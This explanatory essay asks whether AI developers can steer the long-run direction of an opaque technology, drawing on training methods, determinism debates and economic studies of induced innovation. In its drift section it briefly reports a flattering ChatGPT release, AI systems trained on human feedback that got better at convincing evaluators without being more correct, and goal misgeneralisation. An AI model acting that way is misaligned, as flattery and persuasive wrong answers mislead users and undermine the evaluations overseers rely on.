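# Can makers steer the long-run direction of a technology they do not understand?

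## What it means to steer a technology that nobody fully understands

Developers make chatbots and other modern artificial intelligence (AI) systems through training, in which a computer adjusts billions of numbers until the system does well on many examples. The developers choose the examples, the method of adjustment and the score that counts as doing well. They do not write the mechanisms that produce the answers, which form during training and which they can explain only in part. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on this problem, states that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

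People have shaped and used things they did not understand before. Breeders reshaped dogs and cattle long before anyone knew of genes, and doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century without knowing how it relieves pain. An opaque technology is one that works although its makers cannot explain in detail why it does what it does. Makers are the people and organisations that develop a technology, as distinct from those who buy, use or regulate it. They have intentions, but they also face incentives, which are rewards or penalties, such as profit, market share or military advantage, that favour one choice over another whatever the maker intends. How far do those intentions and incentives determine the long-run direction of an opaque technology?

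### How training works

A neural network consists of layers of simple processing units, each layer passing numbers to the next through connections whose strengths are called weights. Before training, the weights are more or less random and the network's output is useless. At each of an enormous number of training steps, a program compares the network's output with the correct one, computes the size of the error (the loss), and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the loss smaller. Training thus searches for a function f that makes the average loss, E[L(f(X), Y)], as small as possible over the training examples, where X is an input and Y the correct output, without any explicit rules about grammar, chemistry or good manners.

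The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes how a chatbot is trained in stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in passages of text, mostly from the internet. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Since good prediction depends on what a text is about, the model's weights come to encode a lot about the world. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but has no particular tendency to help anyone.

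Developers then adjust the base model. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it further on chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output, the output gets a score (the reward signal), and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. For mathematics or computer code, a program can often check the answer and supply the score. No program can check whether advice to a worried parent was good, so developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback. They ask people which of two answers they prefer, train a second network (the reward model) to predict those preferences, and use its predictions as the score. Developers typically alternate between adjusting and testing the model until the results meet their specification, much as a breeder selects animals for their traits without directly altering their genes.

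A product released to the public usually contains more than a trained model. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models with an interface, content filters and web access. Makers can therefore change a product in some ways without changing the models' weights, and the parts around the models include ordinary software that makers can read line by line.

### Degrees of opacity

The people who train a neural network understand the training procedure. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) therefore treats training as transparent and only the finished network as opaque. It attributes the opacity to the very large number of dimensions, the nonlinearity (the effect of one weight depends on many others) and the partly random, error-driven way in which the weights settle.

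As the philosopher of science Eamon Duede (2022) points out in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, anyone with access to a finished network can look up every weight. But the weights are hard to interpret. In a formula that predicts a house's price from its floor area, the coefficient is the price of an extra square metre. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many small decision trees, is too large to grasp as a whole, but a patient reader could still decipher each tree. A deep network is also too large to grasp as a whole, and people generally cannot say what its parts stand for, because the algorithm took shape during training and nobody wrote it down.

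Opacity also depends on what one is trying to find out. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* borrows the philosopher Anders Søgaard's distinction between training opacity, where experts cannot say how the data led to these particular weights, and inference opacity, where they cannot say why this input produces that output. Training opacity can severely hamper a developer who wants to know what a change in the training data will do, since even the order of the examples can alter the result. A developer who wants to know why the product went wrong yesterday faces inference opacity. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) cites a list of sources of opacity that also includes technical illiteracy and corporate or state secrecy, so a regulator may not know things that the maker knows well.

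Nobody fully understands the largest AI systems, but researchers can explain some of what AI models do. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) reviews the successes of interpretability, research that tries to explain an AI system's behaviour from its internal computations. In one, researchers worked out how a language model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Some components detect the repeated name, others suppress it, and others copy the remaining name into the answer. But most such detailed work concerns small models, narrow tasks or artificial tests, and the review finds a substantial gap between explaining one behaviour of GPT-2 Small, an early and tiny language model, and explaining planning or deception in the largest systems.

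A developer can know that a network works without knowing why. They can test it on examples left out of its training and count how often it is right. People can do a lot with this evidence. Duede describes mathematicians who suspected a link between the geometric and algebraic properties of knots. They trained a network to predict one from the other, and it was right about 78% of the time, where chance would have given 25%. They concluded that a link probably existed, and further probing showed which geometric properties mattered most. They then framed a conjecture whose justification did not depend on the network.

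A test shows only that a technology works under the conditions of the test. Without some idea of why it works, its maker has to guess how far the result extends beyond those conditions. According to a rebuttal collected in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, people often claim that the effect found in a drug trial will carry over to ordinary practice, whereas a medical AI system can do markedly worse in another hospital in the same city.

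### What there is to steer

"Steering AI" can mean controlling how one product behaves, for example whether a chatbot admits doubt or refuses to explain how to make a bomb. It can also mean influencing which products get built and in what order, as when a company puts its chips and staff into a medical system this year and postpones a companion app. In the broadest sense, it means influencing the technology's long-run direction, or which of its uses, designs and social effects prevail after decades. Success at one of these does not guarantee success at another, so a company might get exactly the companion chatbot it wanted and still have no influence on whether people in 2060 turn to machines for companionship.

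Much apparent disagreement about control comes from mixing these levels. Dario Amodei, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, likens AI systems to plants that their makers grow. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he calls the progress of the underlying technology "inexorable", but he is optimistic that people can change the order in which things are built, which applications are chosen and how they are released. Edward Lee, an engineer, is gloomier about the largest level in *Are We Losing Control?* He asks who "we" are supposed to be when we steer a technology, and he compares the task to driving on a map that changes with every turn of the wheel. Users respond to a product, and the product then changes in response. He suggests that an entirely different design might have emerged if Facebook's users had been happy to pay for social networking. He thinks engineers never had control,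 though they and others can nudge the technology.

Steering a technology means making a choice that moves the outcome in the intended direction, compared with what would have happened otherwise. A claim that someone steered its long-run direction therefore has to show that the choice made a difference, that the maker intended that difference, and that it lasted.

*The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) formally defines two of these for a feature of the world, such as the prevalence of a keyboard layout, and an event that affects how long the feature lasts. Persistence is the feature's total duration given the event, T. Contingency is the share of that duration which depends on the event, ΔT/T. Suppose that a company introduces a design which then prevails for forty years, and that a rival would otherwise have introduced the same design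 a year later. Persistence is forty years, but contingency is only 1/40, so the company had little influence on the outcome. If a different design would have taken hold permanently without the company, contingency is 1. This second case requires path dependence, the tendency of early events to decide which of several possible outcomes becomes permanent.

The remaining factor in the framework, significance, is the average value of the extra time that the event adds. Multiplying all three factors gives the change in value that the event causes. The calculation leaves out intention, since an accident can matter as much as a plan, but intention has to count when the question is whether someone steered. For example, Lee thinks privacy laws have done little for privacy and have mainly burdened people with small print and pop-up windows. If he is right, the laws made a lasting difference, but their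 drafters did not steer, because this was not the result they intended.

A change to a product's behaviour need only last as long as the product, but a change to a technology's long-run direction must last for decades. The hardest of the three questions is usually whether the choice made a difference at all, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the maker had chosen otherwise. The best available evidence comes from what rivals were already building, or from places where people made the opposite choice.

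### Where outcomes slip away from intentions

Drift is a growing gap between what makers intended and what results, when nobody chose that gap. A company that knowingly trains a chatbot to keep people talking, because longer conversations bring in more money, has not drifted, since it chose to follow an incentive. Drift can enter an AI technology at three points, and a chatbot passes through all of them even when its makers sincerely want it to help people.

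It can enter between the intention and the reward signal. Training needs a number, so the company uses a proxy, a measurable quantity in place of what it really wants. Raters' preferences stand in for helpfulness, and the reward model's predictions stand in for those preferences. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that a mismatch between the developer's true goal and the explicit objective remains even when the objective is learned from human feedback. It adds that even a single person rarely has a coherent goal to match. A rater in a hurry will tend to prefer a chatbot answer that sounds confident or agrees with the user, which is roughly how OpenAI came to release, and then withdraw, a flattering version of ChatGPT in 2025. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an experiment in which feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that an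 answer was correct, but no better at giving correct answers.

Suppose the company fixes this, so that every score in training reflects real help. The network may still learn something other than what the score rewarded. If nearly all the users in the training conversations had their facts straight, agreeing with them would also have helped them, and a network that learned to agree would score as well as one that learned to help. The two would behave differently when a user was convinced of the wrong dose for a medicine. Researchers call this failure goal misgeneralisation, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) stresses that it can occur even with a perfectly specified goal. In the standard demonstration, an agent played a game in which it earned its reward only by collecting a coin. The coin was always in the same place during training. When researchers moved it, the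 agent ignored the coin and went to the old location.

Suppose the chatbot also gives real help in every conversation. Society can still end up with a result nobody wanted. A student who gets excellent help with every essay hands in better essays but may become a worse writer. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) offers a framework that treats performance with AI help and later ability without it as distinct quantities, so good performance with help does not guarantee later ability. The framework shows only what can happen, but the *International AI Safety Report* describes early evidence that reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking and encourage people to trust the output without enough scrutiny. Tests of single conversations would not detect these effects, since each conversation went well.

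These gaps call for different kinds of knowledge. Makers can find many faults in a reward signal by reading the instructions to raters and checking the scores, although a learned reward model is itself an opaque neural network. Opacity hides whether the weights encode "help" or "agree", so a maker has to look inside the network or think of the right test to find out. The effect on a generation of students occurs outside the network, so even a complete explanation of every weight would not explain it.

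### Four positions

People who disagree about steering a technology usually disagree about whether anyone can choose its course, or about what a maker must know to choose it. Many combine the positions below. Amodei, for example, says that progress can't be stopped but that we can choose how to apply it.

Technological determinists hold that technology develops largely independently of what particular people choose. In the version discussed here, physics and competition set the course, so a maker who declines to build something merely leaves it to a rival. Opponents hold that technology could take several courses and that people settle which one it takes through design, investment, law and protest. People also disagree about whether makers must understand a technology to steer it. Some argue that makers who cannot explain why a system behaves as it does cannot predict what it will do in new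 conditions, and so cannot reliably direct it. Others argue that testing and correction are enough, provided that makers observe the results closely and fix what goes wrong in time.

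## The view that physics and competition set the course

The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate all the work in the economy, think this will happen whatever anyone decides. In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil argue that physical constraints and economic incentives have, to a first approximation, already fixed the course of civilisation, so people will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, rather than to the captain of a ship. Barriers can delay the water, but it will still reach the valley floor. The essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs, so its conclusion suits the company, though that doesn't make it wrong.

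### Inventions that several people make at once

Every technology depends on earlier ones. For example, nobody could build a telescope before someone had learned to grind lenses. Barnett and colleagues call this web of dependencies the tech tree, and they argue that people discover it rather than design it.

Inventors often arrive at the same invention at almost the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the process that smelters still use to make aluminium. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain reportedly ran their first jet engines within a month or so of each other in 1937. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for nearly identical telephones. The sociologist Robert Merton thought multiple discovery was the normal pattern in science, and that discoveries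 made only once were the ones that needed explaining. Barnett and colleagues see the same pattern in AI. They infer from the chip-maker Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

If Hall had never been born, the world would have had the same aluminum process in the same year from Héroult, so Hall's contingency, as MacAskill and colleagues use the word, was close to zero. But the two men drew on the same chemistry and lived in similar industrial economies. Their case suggests that a society with the right conditions doesn't depend on any one inventor. It doesn't show that a very different society would have developed the same technology, and a list of things invented twice omits anything people could have invented but never did.

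Societies without contact with each other therefore make a better test. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he met a civilisation that had developed separately from his own for over 10,000 years. The Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigated and terraced fields, street grids around central plazas, currency, monumental stone buildings, tax officials, standing armies, and a monarch above a hereditary nobility. Barnett and colleagues compare this to the eye, which evolved separately in vertebrates and in cephalopods such as the octopus, yet has a cornea, lens, iris and retina in both. They infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution, so societies that face the same problems develop similar solutions.

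### Nuclear weapons as the test of restraint

People have rejected some technologies. The United States nearly ended nuclear power, and human cloning has not become common anywhere. Barnett and colleagues reply that nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectricity do the same job at a similar cost. They think the true test of restraint is a technology with no substitute, such as nuclear weapons, which are orders of magnitude more powerful than conventional ones. Many countries built and stockpiled them despite international efforts to limit their spread.

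They find the same failure in older attempts at control. Catholic monarchs licensed and censored printers but did not stop Protestantism from growing. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, and smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the American government classified strong encryption as a munition, but its restrictions collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet. They regard human cloning as too recent to judge, because it would take many decades to give a country any real advantage and has been feasible for only about one generation. They conclude that people cannot forgo a technology that offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages", although they may be able to delay or regulate it.

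The history of nuclear weapons supports only part of this view. No agreement kept the weapons from existing, but most countries have never built one. The invention of the bomb did not settle which uses of the technology would prevail, including how many states would have the weapons and whether anyone would fire them. Those questions matter at least as much as whether the weapons exist.

Barnett and colleagues think AI clearly offers this kind of advantage, since a machine could in principle perform any task, and a country that refused AI would quickly fall behind. They also think that AI which replaces workers will eventually win out over AI which only assists them. A cleaner with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, but a manufacturer could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. The robots would have to become good and cheap enough, and the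 example does not show that they will. If they do, a developer can only hasten full automation or wait for others to do it. Barnett and colleagues favour hastening it because they expect medical cures and great wealth, though someone could agree that automation is inevitable and still dread it.

### How competition could override what people want

Simultaneous invention doesn't explain why people who dislike a technology end up living with it. Earlier writers described the pressure to accept it but didn't clearly identify the source. The French thinker Jacques Ellul held that people have to adopt whatever works best, which he called *la technique*. Robert Heilbroner argued that machines can change history by changing the material conditions of life, and Langdon Winner described technology as autonomous. The social constructivists, a later school of historians and sociologists, studied how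 particular designs came about and found no autonomous force, only people making decisions according to their interests and ideas.

Dafoe, a political scientist who later joined Google DeepMind to work on AI safety and governance, tried to reconcile the two camps in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). He noted that "technological determinism" had become a term used mainly by critics, and he separated the claims grouped under it. Several of those he described in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, leave plenty of room for choice. In "technological politics", people build their aims into technology, as when planners gave Paris straight boulevards partly so that cavalry could reach rioters. "Technological momentum" means that a system becomes harder to change as it grows. Americans spread their cities out for cars, for example, and now find it hard to create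 dense centres for pedestrians. Another strand stresses that technology changes society in ways nobody intended.

Dafoe's own proposed mechanism, military-economic adaptationism, restricts choice much more. A new technology makes a new way of living possible, and any group is free to ignore it. But if one group adopts it and becomes richer or stronger, that group can outcompete or conquer the others, which then have to adopt the technology too or lose their resources to groups that have. This can happen even if nobody likes the result. Dafoe's example is the agricultural revolution, after which farming societies kept spreading even though the health and welfare of the median person probably fell for a long time.

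Competition can have this effect without a war, because leaders try to anticipate defeat. Dafoe likens them to aircraft engineers, who test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of building planes and seeing which ones crash. He concedes that this anticipation makes the theory harder to check. If a government modernises because it fears its neighbours, a historian could as easily attribute the reforms to a belief in capitalism or national greatness.

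He therefore looked for a society that had openly refused a useful technology, and found one in Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns. In his account, the shoguns gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the skill was lost. This lasted roughly 200 years, until a stronger country intervened. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived from the United States with steamships, demonstrated his cannon and said he would return in a year to finish negotiating. After about fifteen years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn all it could about Western industry.

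The case illustrates the mechanism well, but it also shows that a refusal can last, since the shoguns steered the long-run direction of firearms in Japan for several lifetimes. A determinist would answer that they could do so only because the sea protected them, and that few countries or companies today have such protection.

Statistical evidence also supports the mechanism. In *Technological Change and the International System* (2021), Milner and Solstad found that over the past two hundred years, countries adopted new technologies faster when the international system was less concentrated, which they argue means more competition between states. They also found that government policies to promote adoption were related to concern about rising competition. This is what Dafoe's theory predicts. But the finding concerns how fast countries adopt technologies, which leaves open choices such as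 who will own the power stations when a country adopts electricity. It also means that competitive pressure varies with the state of the world, and Dafoe thinks that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era.

Competitive pressure may also build slowly. Ding and Dafoe argue in *Engines of power* (2023) that general-purpose technologies such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer affect military strength broadly but after a delay, partly by raising productivity elsewhere in the economy. If AI follows that pattern, its military advantages could be overwhelming but slow to arrive, and countries that hold back would have longer before they fell behind militarily.

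### Large scales and small ones

Dafoe thinks that determinists and constructivists disagree partly because they study different scales. Researchers who follow a few people closely tend to conclude that individuals and ideas decide what happens. Those who study change over centuries tend to find trends that nobody controls, such as civilisations' rising energy use and faster transport.

In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he imagined scientists studying how water moves. Some have noticed that wind makes ripples, and others have thrown in rocks and watched the waves spread. Then a colleague reports that the water is highest whenever the moon is overhead. The others would be wrong to dismiss this just because nobody can yet explain how the moon pulls on water. Wind and rocks do move the surface, but scientists who study only those effects will miss the tide.

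Dafoe sees progress in AI as driven by forces larger than individual researchers. Researchers had the basic ideas for training neural networks long before those ideas had much effect, because computing cost too much. Once it became cheap, any doctoral student could run the experiments, so the breakthroughs were unlikely to come much later than they did. This resembles the point about GPT-4, but Dafoe's lesson is that people who hope to influence history should learn where these forces will limit them, so that they can work where their efforts will have lasting effects. He also thinks that a great deal can depend on a few individuals in a crisis, which is partly why he went to work for an AI company. All of this is compatible with a determinism that holds better at large scales. Barnett and colleagues need the stronger claim that developers can have no lasting large-scale effect except on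 timing.

### An illustration with market shares

A hypothetical market shows how competition could defeat good intentions without changing anyone's mind. Suppose that careful developers hold 90% of the market and grow by 10% a year, while unrestrained developers hold 10% and grow by 20%. After t years, the careful developers' share is

0.9 × 1.1^t / (0.9 × 1.1^t + 0.1 × 1.2^t).

Their share falls to about 61% after 20 years, drops below half after about 25, and reaches 22% after 40. By then their sales have grown to 45 times the original level, and none of them has gone out of business or become less careful.

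The outcome depends heavily on how much growth developers give up by being careful. If the unrestrained developers grew by 11% a year instead of 20%, the careful ones would keep their majority for over 240 years. Their share would still shrink, but too slowly to matter much to anyone now alive.

The model also assumes that the growth rates never change, which would make the whole market 188 times larger after 40 years. It leaves out rules, although a government could make everyone take the same precautions and so remove the advantage of skipping them. A determinist can reply that rules have to cover nearly the whole market, or the unrestrained developers will grow somewhere else. The model also leaves out imitation and customers who prefer care, such as a hospital that will pay more for a system with a good safety record. Careful developers might drop their precautions to keep up, so precautions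 would disappear faster than the market shares suggest. Unrestrained developers might also adopt precautions once they had a reputation to lose.

### Whether rough outlines settle the details

Barnett and colleagues claim only that societies converge roughly, and even this has exceptions. They list the wheel among the inventions that distant civilisations reached independently. Drago, an entrepreneur who thinks AI that assists people could compete with full automation, replies in *Technocalvinism* that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport. Some historians explain this by a lack of animals suited to pulling carts. Drago answers that people can push a wheelbarrow, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded goods onto the animals' backs. He adds that large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas never developed states, and that people there coordinated in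 other ways.

Societies that converge can still differ in ways that matter enormously to the people in them. *Water Above the Ocean*, a response by a self-described technodeterminist, gives the example of the British Empire. Britain was always going to lose its large colonies because it was too small to run them forever. But Canada and Australia became independent gradually and peacefully, while independence in India displaced millions of people and hundreds of thousands died. Someone who correctly predicted the end of the empire would have missed these differences. Similarly, two countries could both automate nearly all work but differ in who owns the machines, or whether people without jobs have any political power.

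The best determinist reply is that competition also shapes details. If a safety check slows down a product, or a generous welfare system makes a country weaker, rivals without them will gain ground. People are free to choose only details that barely weaken them against rivals, or that burden everyone. That seems right but incomplete, and it makes the dispute partly about how much a given choice weakens those who make it. In the hypothetical market, a precaution that takes one percentage point off a developer's growth may last for centuries, while one that takes off ten points loses its majority within a generation.

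Dafoe adds that even when there is a real choice between paths, people may struggle to use it. Someone has to find two workable next steps that others are not already pursuing, when companies would pay well to know of even one. They then have to foresee where each step would lead, including its indirect effects. This is a reason to doubt that people can steer well, but it doesn't show that only one path exists.

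### Whether evidence could count against it

Drago also argues that nothing could refute the Mechanize position. Mechanize's founders first claim that technologies emerge almost spontaneously once they are possible, but later limit this to technologies with decisive advantages. If people fail to develop something, a determinist can always say that its advantages were not decisive. For example, a determinist could say that the wheel offered the Aztecs no decisive advantage, because wheels are less useful without oxen.

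A determinist can meet the objection by judging a technology's advantages before anyone knows whether people will adopt it. Military planners or investors could assess the two conditions that Barnett and colleagues name, which are that the technology has no good substitute and that its benefits are large and quick. It would count against the theory if a technology met both conditions and every capable country still gave it up for several generations. Dafoe's mechanism is easier to test, because it predicts that stronger competition will bring faster adoption. Milner and Solstad did find this relationship, when they could have found none. But their result supports a more modest claim than the one Mechanize makes, that competition increases the disadvantages of refusing a technology.

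The Mechanize version still lacks a time limit. Its founders accept that people can delay a technology, so any refusal that has not yet ended can count as a delay. *Water Above the Ocean* observes that some ice has stayed frozen for over a million years, although water runs downhill. Delay also matters because a slower transition gives society more time to adapt and prepare. A thirty-year delay to full automation would be consistent with Barnett and colleagues' claim, but it would give a generation working lives that it would otherwise have lost.

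## The view that people choose among several possible courses

Competition can put some of those who refuse a technology at a disadvantage and still leave several courses open. Historians and sociologists have defended this view mostly with case studies, which are vivid but rarely show what would have happened otherwise. Economists have found firmer evidence by measuring how inventors respond when prices change.

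### Who decided what a bicycle should be

The social constructivists' best-known case is the bicycle. In the 1980s the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker studied how the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s, the penny-farthing, gave way to the low machine with two equal wheels that people still ride. They found that riders at the time disagreed about what a better bicycle would be, although in hindsight the change looks like steady progress towards the better design. Athletic young men liked the high wheel because it was fast and took nerve to ride. Women who wore long skirts, and older men, considered it dangerous. Makers therefore had different problems to solve depending on whose complaints they listened to, and they tried many designs.

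The air-filled tyre helped to end the argument over high and low bicycles. John Boyd Dunlop introduced it in 1888 to reduce vibration. Racing cyclists, who did not mind vibration, laughed at it until riders with air tyres began to win races. After that, racers wanted the tyre for speed, while other cyclists wanted it for comfort. A low bicycle with air tyres was faster than a high one, so the remaining supporters of the high wheel gave it up.

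The case is good evidence that users help decide what counts as an improvement, but weaker evidence that the bicycle could have ended up very different. Air tyres won races because they were faster, and a determinist would say that physics determined the outcome once somebody had fitted them. People made choices at every step, but nobody chose the outcome. Dunlop offered his tyre for comfort, and racers adopted it because it was fast.

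Another argument for choice relies on moments when a single decision mattered enormously. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. If he had reported an attack, his superiors might have started a nuclear war, which would have changed the history of nearly every technology.

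Petrov's decision is evidence against the idea that the course of civilisation is already fixed, but it is much weaker evidence that makers can choose that course. Petrov was using a machine that other people had built, and he was trying to make the right decision on one night. History can depend on such moments without anyone being able to steer it. The more it depends on them, the harder it is to foresee where a deliberate choice will lead.

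### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

Someone who thinks that people will eventually build every useful technology can still care which comes first. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development, a policy of speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones so that the protection arrives in time. Drago gives the example of computer security, where he sees no reason in principle why tools for attack have to come before tools for defense.

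Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in 2035 and the defence against it in 2040. If each year without the defence carries a 2% chance of irreversible disaster, the chance over the five years is 1 − 0.98^5, or almost 10%. A government that brings the defence forward by five years removes that risk. Both technologies exist by 2040 either way, so a determinist who looked only at which technologies people ended up with would see no difference.

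Drago's main historical example is renewable energy. For a long time nothing could replace fossil fuels at a similar price, but governments and investors paid for solar and wind power anyway. Solar power became cheaper as producers made more of it, a pattern called a learning curve, and it can now compete on cost.

This is a strong reply to the founders of Mechanize, who regard energy as an easy case for restraint because it has many substitutes. Whether a technology has a good substitute depends partly on what people funded decades earlier. If people can create substitutes on purpose, the list of technologies that nobody can refuse isn't fixed.

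Some of Drago's other examples are weaker. He cites the Apollo programme, which took people to the moon long before any market would have and gave makers of integrated circuits an early customer. But the United States paid for Apollo because it was competing with the Soviet Union, the kind of pressure determinists emphasise. He also argues that modern AI is a product of choice. Google published the design of the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots, when secrecy might have been more profitable, and donors funded OpenAI without expecting a return. Drago concludes that such decisions brought general AI decades closer. They probably sped it up, but "decades" is hard to reconcile with Dafoe's point that cheap computing made the breakthroughs likely anyway.

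Drago wants developers to favour AI that assists people, such as models that a single user trains and controls. His company, Workshop Labs, is building these, so like Mechanize he has a commercial interest in his conclusion. He thinks researchers have real influence because so few can advance the field. Meta reportedly offered one researcher a billion dollars, and it would hardly have done so if the next candidate had been just as good. But he thinks time is limited, because ordinary people can pay for AI that assists them only while they have incomes, and they may lose those incomes if automation comes first.

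Amodei wrote in 2025 that "we can't stop the bus, but we can steer it", and he particularly wanted interpretability to become reliable before AI became extremely powerful. He expected interpretability to take another five to ten years, but he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. On those dates, extremely powerful AI would arrive before reliable interpretability.

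One of his remedies was to restrict exports of advanced chips to China. If democracies had a lead of a year or two, they could use part of it to wait for interpretability to catch up. Without a lead, he thought, any slowdown would be essentially impossible. His plan for changing the order therefore required some control over the pace. So does differential development in general, since changing which of two technologies comes first requires speeding one up or slowing the other down.

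### What inventors do when prices change

Economists call the influence of profit on what inventors work on "directed technical change". This influence is hard to measure because cause and effect run both ways. Companies develop more drugs for diseases with many paying patients, but a good new drug also attracts more paying patients. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, avoided this problem by using the ageing of the American population, which drug companies could not have caused.

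They began with a simple model. Suppose that the company with the best drug for a disease earns profits of π a year until a rival replaces it, and that better drugs appear at a rate of n a year. With an interest rate of r, owning the best drug is worth π/(r + n). If a dollar of research produces better drugs at a rate of d, companies will go on investing until that dollar earns back exactly one dollar:

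dπ/(r + n) = 1, which gives n = dπ − r.

New drugs appear faster where profits are larger or the science is easier. If diseases differ enough in how difficult the science is, those differences largely determine where progress happens, and markets hardly matter. If the differences are small, whoever determines profits can influence what companies invent.

To measure how much markets matter, Acemoglu and Linn divided prescription drugs into 33 categories and used surveys to find out how much people of each age spent on each category. They then calculated how the potential market for each category changed between 1970 and 2000, as the large generation born after the Second World War moved into middle age. They held each age group's spending pattern fixed so that a successful drug could not enlarge its own market in their figures.

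A 1% larger potential market led to about 4% more new drugs, excluding generics. The actual market also grew by about 4% for each 1% of growth in the potential one, so the number of new drugs rose roughly in line with sales. Other researchers have found a much weaker response. *Market size and pharmaceutical innovation*, which uses worldwide deaths from each disease to try to separate cause from effect, estimates that a 10% larger market brings only 2.5% more treatments. Both results indicate that companies develop more drugs when the market is larger, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

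Vaccine policy provides better evidence of steering than the baby boom, which nobody planned in order to redirect medical research. Acemoglu and Linn describe research by the economist Amy Finkelstein on three American policies that made vaccines more profitable. The policies were a recommendation to vaccinate all infants against hepatitis B, public payment for flu vaccination of older people, and a fund to protect some manufacturers against lawsuits. Companies responded by running significantly more clinical trials of vaccines against the diseases concerned.

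The same incentives lead companies to neglect people who cannot pay, so some buyers have far more influence than others over what makers invent. The economist Michael Kremer argues that these incentives are why companies do too little research on malaria and other diseases of poor countries.

Energy prices also influence invention. Acemoglu and Linn cite a study of air conditioners sold by Sears, an American retailer. Between 1960 and 1980, the typical model became much cheaper but hardly more efficient. Over the next decade, its cost barely changed but its efficiency improved greatly, which the researchers attributed to higher energy prices.

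*Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (Popp, 2002) looked for this pattern across a wide range of technologies, using American patents from 1970 to 1994. According to a 1999 draft, Popp sorted energy patents into 22 groups, from solar power to the reuse of industrial waste heat, and measured each group as a share of all patents so that a general increase in patenting would not look like a response to energy prices. Both higher energy prices and a better stock of existing knowledge led to more energy patents. But in most groups patenting peaked in the late 1970s, while energy prices kept rising until 1981. Popp attributes this to diminishing returns to research, with each invention making the next one harder to find. This partly supports the determinists, since high prices can lead people to search for inventions but cannot guarantee that there are many left to find.

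The short-run response was also small. *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016) reports that Popp's estimate implies a 10% rise in energy prices increases the share of energy patents by about 0.6%. It also notes that national figures can mislead, since a shock to the whole economy could affect both energy prices and invention.

Aghion and colleagues therefore compared 3,412 patent holders in the car industry, mostly companies, between 1986 and 2005. They called patents for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles clean and those for combustion engines dirty, and counted only inventions with patents in the United States, Europe and Japan. Carmakers sell in different countries, so a rise in American fuel tax matters more to some than to others. The researchers estimated each company's exposure to each country's fuel prices from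 where it had sought patents before 1986. If a company had filed 20 patents in the United States and 10 in Germany, American prices made up two thirds of its average fuel price and German prices one third, before an adjustment for the size of each economy.

When a company faced fuel prices that were 10% higher, it produced about 10% more clean patents and 6% fewer dirty ones. Higher electricity prices had the opposite effect, although the estimates were less precise. This makes growing concern about the climate less likely to explain the results, because it might have raised fuel prices and clean patenting together but would probably have raised electricity prices too. The result for clean patents depends somewhat on the statistical method. Aghion and colleagues found no clear effect on them using one alternative method, though they had reasons to distrust it.

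In 2005 companies filed about 60 clean patents for every 100 dirty ones. On the main estimates, fuel prices would have had to be about 40% higher for the numbers to be equal, ignoring the fact that clean inventions encourage further ones. A government could bring about a rise that large, but it would have to do so through the fuel tax, because it doesn't control the world price of oil. When Aghion and colleagues looked at fuel taxes alone, a 10% increase was associated with only about 4% more clean patents and 2% fewer dirty ones. On those figures, a government would have had to more than double the tax to make the numbers equal.

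Two other policies, research subsidies and limits on exhaust emissions, had no clear effect on clean patents. The subsidies mostly supported fuel efficiency, and they did increase patents for more efficient combustion engines. So they may have achieved their purpose without moving companies towards a different kind of car.

Patents also don't determine how carmakers use an invention. Aghion and colleagues note that between 1980 and 2004, the fuel efficiency of passenger cars rose 6.5% while their horsepower rose 80%. Engineers had made engines much better, but carmakers used most of the improvement to make cars more powerful and larger instead of saving fuel. They could have used the same knowledge to build more economical cars, and higher fuel prices would have given them a reason to.

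In these studies, makers mostly respond to conditions that others set. A government steers technology when it taxes fuel to encourage cleaner cars and companies do more research on them as a result. Millions of drivers who buy smaller cars to save money can also change what companies research, but they are not steering, because they do not intend that change. Economic incentives have a powerful effect on technology, as Barnett and colleagues say, but people set some of those incentives. The evidence is less encouraging for an individual maker who wants to go against them. It does not rule out a determined maker making a difference, because none of the studies measured what makers intended.

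### Two technologies that governments held back

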